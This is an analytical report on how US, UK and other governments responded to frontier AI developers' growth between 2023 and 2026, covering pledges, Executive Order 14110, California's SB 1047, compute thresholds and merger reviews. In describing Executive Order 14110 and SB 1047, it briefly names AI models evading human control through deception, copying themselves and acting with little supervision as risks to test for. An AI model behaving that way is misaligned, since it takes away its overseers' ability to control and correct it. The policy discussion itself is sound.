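# How governments have responded to the growth of frontier AI developers

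## Frontier AI developers, their growth and the tools of oversight

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, from writing software to summarising case law, and other firms can build it into their own products. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, names three US developers with a clear lead: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 and which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. It also lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as frontier developers. The *New AI Companies Data Hub*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, adds Elon Musk's xAI.

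Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have collected voluntary pledges from frontier AI developers, examined who controls them, written laws for their models and, in June 2026, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. Over the same years, the companies grew very fast, their models became far more capable, and incidents involving those models accumulated. Size, capability and incidents are separate reasons for scrutiny and call for different remedies. For example, a competition authority can break up a company without making its models any safer.

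### Growth in value and revenue

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reached $1 billion in revenue within a year, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026). It was valued at $157 billion in October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, and at $852 billion in March 2026. Anthropic started later and grew faster. Its revenue rose 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), implying revenue of about $0.4 billion in 2024. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI becomes a $852 billion giant with record-breaking $122B funding round*, and at $965 billion in May, according to a timeline by the software company Pinggy.

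Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI took in $10 billion that quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record. The company was worth $1.3 trillion at the close of trading that day, according to Bhuiyan (2026) in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*.

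| Date | Company | Valuation | Revenue at about that time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | $27bn | $1bn within a year of ChatGPT's launch | Epoch AI; Constellation Research |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $157bn | $300m a month (August) | Fortune |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | $300bn | $13bn, annualised | Epoch AI |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852bn | $2bn a month | Constellation Research |
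| November 2026 | OpenAI | $1.25tn (sought) | $10bn in the third quarter | The Straits Times |
| 2024 | Anthropic | – | about $0.4bn in the year | derived from PYMNTS |
| July 2025 | Anthropic | – | $5bn, annualised | Epoch AI |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380bn | $4.6bn in 2025 | Neowin; PYMNTS |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965bn | $11.6bn in the second quarter | Pinggy; Nolan |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $1.3tn (first day's close) | $17bn in the third quarter | Bhuiyan; Nolan |

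Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent month or so scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is well above the revenue in the accounts. A private valuation is usually "post-money", which Epoch AI defines as the value of a company including the capital it has just raised. It is based on the price that a few investors agreed to pay for a small part of the company. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is weaker evidence of its value, because it is the valuation at which the company was trying to raise money.

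Estimates of a company's value can differ even when its share price is public. Before its IPO, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reported that this valued the company at up to $1.02 trillion, while ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) reported $1.4 trillion. Dividing these values by $78 gives about 13 billion and 18 billion shares respectively. The larger count probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' options. On that count, the first day's closing price of just over $97 valued the company at about $1.7 trillion.

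Google DeepMind is not in the table because it is a division of a much larger company, whose value depends mainly on search and advertising.

### Four routes from growth to scrutiny

Growth alone does not give a government grounds to act, but it could lead to scrutiny if it brings market power, dependence on a few suppliers, more dangerous capabilities, or risk to ordinary investors. Each of these routes is a hypothesis, with different predictions about which authority acts, under what law and against whom.

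One argument that frontier AI developers have market power is that a few of them take most of the sales. OpenAI and Anthropic take about 89% of the sales in a group of 34 AI start-ups tracked by the news site The Information, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. That share overstates their dominance because the group excludes Google, which is not a start-up. Anthropic alone receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to language models through programming interfaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Amazon and Google each hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and also supply its computing, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

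However, prices are falling and the market leader has changed. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. OpenAI was earning more than Anthropic in early 2026 but much less by the summer, which is hard to reconcile with an entrenched monopoly. If market power nevertheless explains the scrutiny, competition authorities should be the ones acting, and they should be examining market shares, exclusive contracts and shareholdings, regardless of what the models can do.

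Dependence is a separate concern, and it can arise even in a competitive market. A ministry or bank that builds its daily work around one model has a problem if the supplier fails, changes its terms or withdraws the model. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, and the US Department of Defense has a contract with OpenAI for AI services on classified systems. Still, usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, much of it without long-term commitments, so many customers are free to leave. The developers themselves depend on a few suppliers. Anthropic told investors that it had at times wanted more computing than cloud providers would sell it, and that missing certain payments could trigger defaults across its other agreements.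 A government worried about dependence would act mostly as a buyer or a security planner, through contracts, procurement rules and lists of trusted suppliers.

Developers with more revenue and easier fundraising can also buy more computing, which generally makes models more capable, including at things that could do great harm. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. By November 2026 the company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The link between money and danger is loose, though, because developers use much of this capacity to serve customers, and a poorer company with better methods can also build a capable model. The sequence of events in 2026 makes it plausible that growth prompts government action by making models more capable. The Center for American Progress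 traces President Trump's executive order of June 2026 on frontier models to Anthropic's announcement in April that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. On this hypothesis, officials should attach their demands to particular models and their test results, and should treat a small developer with an equally capable model the same way.

Ordinary investors became exposed in November 2026, when Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for individuals, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Many more people will own the stock without choosing it, because US retirement accounts, known as 401(k) plans, often hold funds that track share indexes. In May 2026 Nasdaq changed its rules so that some very large new companies could enter its main index quickly, ABC News reports. The share price rose sharply, from roughly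 $82 in late November to above $110 on 1 December. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the sale could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The securities regulator is the natural authority for these risks, and its tool is disclosure to shareholders. Its reach is widest over companies that sell shares to the public, and OpenAI does not expect to list before 2027.

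A simpler alternative to all four routes is that governments react when something goes wrong. ABC News attributes part of the growing public concern about catastrophic risk to security incidents that Anthropic disclosed, and an incident can draw officials' attention to a company of any size. Timing alone cannot show which explanation is right, because revenue, capability and the number of known incidents all rose in 2026. Better evidence comes from the legal basis of a measure, the trigger officials named when they took it, and how they treated companies that were similar in one respect but different in another.

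### The instruments, from disclosure to licensing

Disclosure leaves a developer the most freedom. The company publishes information because a law requires it or because it has promised to, but still decides for itself which models to release. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a test shows danger. A system card accompanies a new model and reports its tests and safeguards. A company that sells shares to the public must also publish a prospectus, as Anthropic did in October 2026. A developer's safety claims are its public statements about how dangerous or safe its models are and what it will do about the danger. Outsiders can use these documents to compare those claims with the developer's later conduct, but they cannot check from the documents alone whether the tests were any good.

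An incident report is a notice to an authority that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Requiring these reports takes away the developer's choice about whether to tell the government bad news. But a report comes after the event, and it depends on the developer noticing the event and judging it serious enough to report.

Pre-release access lets government staff test a model before the public can use it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. Access gives officials no formal power to block a release, but it gives them a chance to ask for changes. OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models before launching them in June 2026 and then, at the government's request, offered them at first only to a small group of partners.

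An audit is an examination by a party independent of the developer, against a stated standard, that ends in a stated conclusion. In a financial audit, for example, an outside accountant checks a company's accounts against accounting rules and signs an opinion on them. An expert who spends a week trying to misuse a model and then describes the results has done a useful test, but it is not an audit because it lacks a standard and a conclusion. Someone must also bear the cost if an examination leads to legal claims. Franzen notes that some of Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators expose the company to unlimited liability for certain claims by third parties.

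Under a restriction order, the government itself decides that a developer must withdraw a particular model, delay it or limit who may use it. Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before releasing any model, whereas a developer subject only to orders may release a model unless officials intervene. Critics use the term *de facto* licensing when no law requires permission but companies act as if one did. The Center for American Progress applies the term to US practice since June 2026, although that month's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

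This ranking assumes that all the instruments are equally binding, which is often untrue. A disclosure law with heavy fines may constrain a company more than a government test it can decline.

### Size thresholds

Legislators rarely want to put such duties on every university and start-up that trains a model, so they draw a line. A size threshold is a figure for training compute or revenue above which a legal duty applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in units called FLOP (floating-point operations). A short formula gives a good estimate:

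training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. For each token, the computer performs two operations per parameter: it multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the formula includes only the parameters in use.

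Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. The Act uses this term for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The figure is well below the 10^26 FLOP at which California's transparency law begins to apply. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

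Compute has advantages as a legal test. A developer can calculate it before training starts, so nobody crosses the threshold by accident and small firms can be sure they are exempt. But it is a poor measure of danger. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a model just under the threshold today may be able to do more than a model far above it could a few years ago. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers and pass on much of its skill. Letting a finished model reason for longer, or connecting it to software tools, adds ability without adding training compute. The total also doesn't show what a model learned. A modest model trained on data about viruses could be more dangerous in that field than a huge model trained on novels. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the rate at which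 Anthropic's spending on compute is growing, a developer would move from the EU's threshold to California's in about 20 months.

Revenue has its own problems as a measure of power. California reserves its stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold would have excluded Anthropic in 2024, when it had revenue of roughly $0.4 billion but was already training frontier models. The test is almost meaningless for Google or Meta, because advertising alone puts them far over it. Companies that let anyone download their models for free may have great influence but earn little from it. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was well under two-thirds of Anthropic's, but it still had the larger consumer business.

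## From voluntary pledges to the first federal reporting duty, 2023 to January 2025

In July 2023 President Joe Biden's White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. This was the first major US measure aimed at frontier AI developers, and it had no size threshold or legal force. Governments then tried stronger measures: a federal reporting duty, testing by public institutes, and a California bill with compulsory audits. By the end of January 2025, California's governor had vetoed the bill and Biden's successor, Donald Trump, had repealed the reporting duty.

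### The White House commitments

Eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The signers made eight promises. They would red-team their models (attack them to find flaws) and share information about risks with governments and each other. They would protect their model weights, the parameters that a thief could copy to run the model, and reward outsiders who reported security holes. They would also help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, report publicly on what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

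In July the promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company that stayed behind the leaders would never have built a covered model. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signer's own best. It did not explain in either version how to measure power, and it set up no way to monitor what the companies did.

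Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording from the commitments. The promise on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company described cybersecurity for its weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limited which staff could access the weights. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described.

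The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated content, but half the companies made no image or audio models and so had nothing to label. The other half averaged 84%.

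These scores measure published evidence, so a company's conduct may be better or worse than its score. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret, so a zero for security does not mean that its model weights were unprotected. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the pledges. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, for example, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway.

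The first seven signers averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Company size may also explain the gap, since large companies have more staff to write and publish safety documents.

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 Biden made part of this reporting compulsory. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the Commerce Department to collect information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined such a model as one that is broadly useful, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control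 through deception.

A president needs a statute to impose such a duty on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure goods needed for national defence. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the order relied on Title VII of the Act, which lets the government gather information, and not on Title I, which contains the Act's main power to compel companies. Officials could therefore demand information from a developer, but the order did not let them delay or block a release.

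Developers had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model weights, and how they kept them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on testing, the results had to cover any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

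Because the definition of a dual-use model was hard to apply, the order set provisional thresholds. Reporting was compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed would reach the general model threshold in

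10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

Real training runs use only part of the theoretical maximum. At 40%, the same cluster would need about a month.

The biological threshold, a thousandth of the general one, brought in small specialised models that the general figure would have missed.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Act to compel reports, according to the law firm Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024). Commerce ran a pilot survey that year, and in September it proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the rule as an extension of the bureau's long-standing surveys of the defence industry. By October, developers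 had told Commerce about their red-team results, training plans and large clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). That fact sheet names no company and gives no results, so it doesn't show whether the reports changed any decision about a model.

Some Republicans in Congress argued that collecting this information misused the Act, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to Reuters in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). A general freeze on new regulations stopped Commerce from completing its proposed permanent rule. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced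 Artificial Intelligence*.

The general threshold of 10^26 operations may never have applied to a finished model while the order was in force. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after the repeal. The duty still had some effect before then because it also covered training plans and computing clusters. If it had covered only released models, it would probably have produced no reports.

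### Testing institutes and the Seoul commitments

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not given the UK's new AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, which cites Politico.

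The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 the institute signed separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. These agreements were not legally binding either, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Even so, the White House reported in October 2024 that testing before release had begun.

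According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the US institute survived the repeal of Biden's order because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US renamed its own CAISI that June.

The UK and South Korea hosted a second summit in May 2024, which produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. They included Mistral AI, Samsung, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and the main US companies. More had joined by February 2025.

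The Seoul promises were more specific than those made to the White House. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, according to the law firm Freshfields. If it could not keep the risk below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to publish details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. However, each company chose its own thresholds, so even a lenient framework could satisfy the pledge.

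By March 2025 at least eleven companies had published frameworks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Ten of the eleven were among the original sixteen signers of the Seoul commitments, but the commitments did not prompt all ten frameworks, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023. The number of frameworks also does not show whether companies will keep the harder promise, to hold back a dangerous model. Outsiders can judge that only when a model approaches a threshold and the company has to decide what to do. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led a report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed the commitments but said regulation would need to accompany them.

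### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed such regulation, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, as well as some models that other developers made by extensively retraining a covered model. From 2027, a state agency supervised by a new Board of Frontier Models would have set the compute thresholds.

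The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; and comparable disasters, including ones caused by a model acting with little human supervision. Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable.

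The developer made that judgement itself, so this was not licensing. The state's attorney general could sue afterwards. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare the developer's protocol with those of companies that had similarly powerful models.

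The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and it would have protected employees who reported violations. From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance and internal controls. The auditor would have signed a report listing any violations. The public would have seen a redacted version, and the attorney general could have requested the full text. The White House and Seoul pledges gave no outsider comparable access.

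The legislature justified the bill by what future models might be able to do, including helping to create weapons of mass destruction. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, also raised the issue of corporate power, calling the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill, as Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's lead in AI.

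Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the size threshold. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did not.

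Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The two objections can be reconciled if the aim is to regulate by risk, but they call for different amendments. One way to address the first is to set a much lower threshold for biological models, as Biden's order did and SB 1047 did not. The second objection is weaker, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so when most of its users are drafting emails. There is therefore reason to base a law meant to prevent catastrophes on the model itself as well as its ordinary uses.

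### Pledges nobody could enforce

Vague wording made the White House commitments hard to check, let alone enforce. Companies promised to "empower" their safety teams and to protect children, without saying what would count as success. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend tailoring pledges to each company, because a promise to guard model weights is barely relevant to a business that hardly develops models, and having signers report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months. The White House followed some of this advice in 2024, in a separate set of pledges against AI-generated sexual abuse images.

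The institutes' experience suggests that a promise can work without legal force if it is narrow enough. Under the US agreements, each company dealt with one government body and had a specific thing to provide, and testing followed within about two months. The Bletchley promise also concerned access, but most of the companies were slow to keep it. With so few cases, the difference could equally be that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that signed the US agreements, were more willing to cooperate.

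Legal force did not make a measure last, either. Trump ended the reporting duty by signing an order, while the voluntary commitments formally remained in place because nobody had withdrawn them. A statute is harder to undo, but legislators must first overcome the companies' objections. When California legislated again in 2025, with SB 53, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits to satisfy opponents, according to the California State Assembly.

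## Competition authorities and control of the companies, 2023 to 2026

Under existing law, competition authorities could demand internal documents without the companies' consent, and some could block a merger or attach conditions to it. From late 2023 they used these powers to examine how much control Microsoft, Amazon and Google had gained over OpenAI and Anthropic by investing in them. None of the British cases led to a remedy. In the United States, two state attorneys general used charity law rather than competition law to win binding safety conditions from OpenAI in October 2025.

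### Influence without a takeover

Frontier AI developers need large amounts of computing power, which few companies can supply. The largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build AI models. When one of them invests in a developer, it becomes the developer's shareholder, supplier and competitor at once. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, studied three such partnerships. Its report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) put the publicly reported investments at $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic.

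Much of this money was due to return to the investors. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, as much as Amazon had first agreed to invest, and at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google's reported investment. The FTC calls this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion, gets it all back as payment for computing, and spends $2.4 billion on providing that computing. It has paid $2.4 billion for a stake that would have cost any other investor $4 billion. The advantage shrinks when computing is scarce, because the company could have sold the same capacity to someone else. Still, an investor without a cloud business cannot make such an offer, and rival cloud companies lose a very large customer.

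Exclusive contracts make a developer more dependent on its cloud provider. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. Switching providers is also slow for technical reasons. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after that agreement. Amazon and Google design AI chips that customers can use only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips would have to rewrite software to leave.

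Investors also learn things that a competitor normally would not. According to the FTC, at least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Some investors had the right to be consulted on important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on the board of OpenAI's parent for a time.

The developers also gained a lot. They got discounted computing and could reach business customers through their partners' clouds. In late 2023, other developers were waiting months to rent AI chips.

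### The FTC's study

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to answer questions about their business without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 the commission sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked for their contracts with each other, their reasons for the deals, any rights over each other's decisions, and their own analyses of the effect on competition. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their report in January 2025.

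At least one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and its cloud contract, but internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked. One listed the chance of a large cloud contract first among the reasons for its partnership. Another noted that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, since it could resell the capacity or use it itself if the partner ran out of money. At least one partnership effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the model reached the partner's cloud.

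The FTC staff were also concerned that cloud companies might favour their partners when computing was scarce. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing to train models. This is evidence of a shortage, but not of a decision to withhold computing from rivals, and the staff did not know whether the shortage had lasted. Because the FTC had to protect trade secrets, readers often cannot tell which company a finding concerns.

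The staff did not decide whether anyone had broken the law, or even whether the partnerships had harmed competition. They would have needed evidence from rivals and others in the market to decide that, and they had questioned only the partners.

Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said the report showed how such partnerships can "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible effects. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson told readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. But he shared the underlying worry, writing that AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the largest technology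 companies and that the FTC had to prevent them from weakening that challenge by controlling the challengers. President Trump made him chair of the FTC a few days later.

### The British merger cases

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block a merger or order changes to it, but it must first show that a deal legally counts as one. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out three requirements:

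- the two businesses have come under common ownership or control;
- the target's UK turnover is above a threshold, or the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK;
- the CMA acts within four months of the deal's completion or of the main facts becoming known.

Only then does the CMA ask whether the deal substantially reduces competition.

UK merger law has three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect the target's commercial policy. The next is *de facto* control, the ability to determine that policy. The highest is a controlling interest, which also gives the investor legal control. An investor's move to a higher level can count as a new merger. The boundary between material influence and *de facto* control is not precise, so the CMA looks at how the companies deal with each other in practice as well as at their contracts.

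| Deal | Decision | Finding on control | Why the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft had acquired a business | No realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Left open | Turnover and 25% tests not met |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Not a merger |
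| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but not *de facto* control | No new change of control |

In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all the staff of Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treated this as a merger, on the grounds that a team's know-how is the core of a business that develops AI models. To reach the 25% threshold, the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's product and measured visits to chatbot websites, although Inflection added at most five percentage points. It then cleared the deal because Pi had few users and competitors did not regard it as much of a threat. The law firm Weil called the decision a significant expansion in how the CMA applies its powers. The decision means a large company cannot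 avoid British merger control simply by hiring a start-up's staff without buying the company.

Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic raised the more basic question of whether the CMA had jurisdiction to review it. The notes Amazon received could convert only into non-voting shares, and neither the computing contract nor the licence was exclusive, but Amazon had the right to advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) noted that such rights could contribute to material influence, but did not decide whether Amazon had it. Anthropic's UK turnover was below the threshold, then £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service for which the two companies had a combined share of 25% or more. An industry association, CCIA (2024), had argued that a 25% share was implausible because the CMA itself had counted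 more than 300 competitors in developing foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models).

Google had similar rights to consult and advise Anthropic, some of them in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's deal, according to its *Summary of phase 1 decision*. The Herald reported that Anthropic's turnover would have ruled out one route to a review in Google's case too. Still, the episode suggests that an authority that relies on public announcements may miss the most important terms.

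In the OpenAI case, the CMA wanted to know whether a crisis at the company in November 2023 showed that Microsoft now controlled it. On 17 November the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Microsoft hired Altman and offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and by 21 November Altman had his job back and most of the board was leaving.

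After reviewing both companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced the events around Altman's dismissal and return but had not driven them. The board's reasons for dismissing him had nothing to do with Microsoft, and the staff's revolt also helped to bring him back. Over the longer term, Microsoft had used its money, its computing and its rights over OpenAI's technology to push OpenAI's plans towards Microsoft's commercial aims. But OpenAI had found new investors and made a deal with Apple, and in January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which let OpenAI plan data centres with other partners. The CMA found "a high level of material influence" but not control.

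That change of contract came more than a year into the CMA's inquiry. The law firm Macfarlanes suggests that the inquiry may have contributed to changes in the partnership. If so, the case loosened Microsoft's hold on OpenAI without an order, but OpenAI also needed more computing power and had its own reasons to seek other suppliers. The BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe* reports that critics saw political pressure behind the decision. In January the government had replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. The CMA's published reasoning can explain the decision without political pressure, but the law leaves so much to judgement that the reasoning cannot rule it out. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said the partnership had not received "a clean bill of health" on competition.

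Timing was the more fundamental obstacle. The CMA did not investigate Microsoft's first investment in 2019, when AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time OpenAI was important, the four-month limit had passed, so the CMA could open a review only if Microsoft's control increased further. Anthropic has also since grown large enough to meet the turnover test. Britain raised the threshold to £100 million in January 2025, but if only 1% of Anthropic's $17 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from the UK, that would be $170 million in three months. A new deal that gave Amazon or Google more influence over Anthropic would therefore be much easier for the CMA to review than the original investments.

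### The European Commission and Germany

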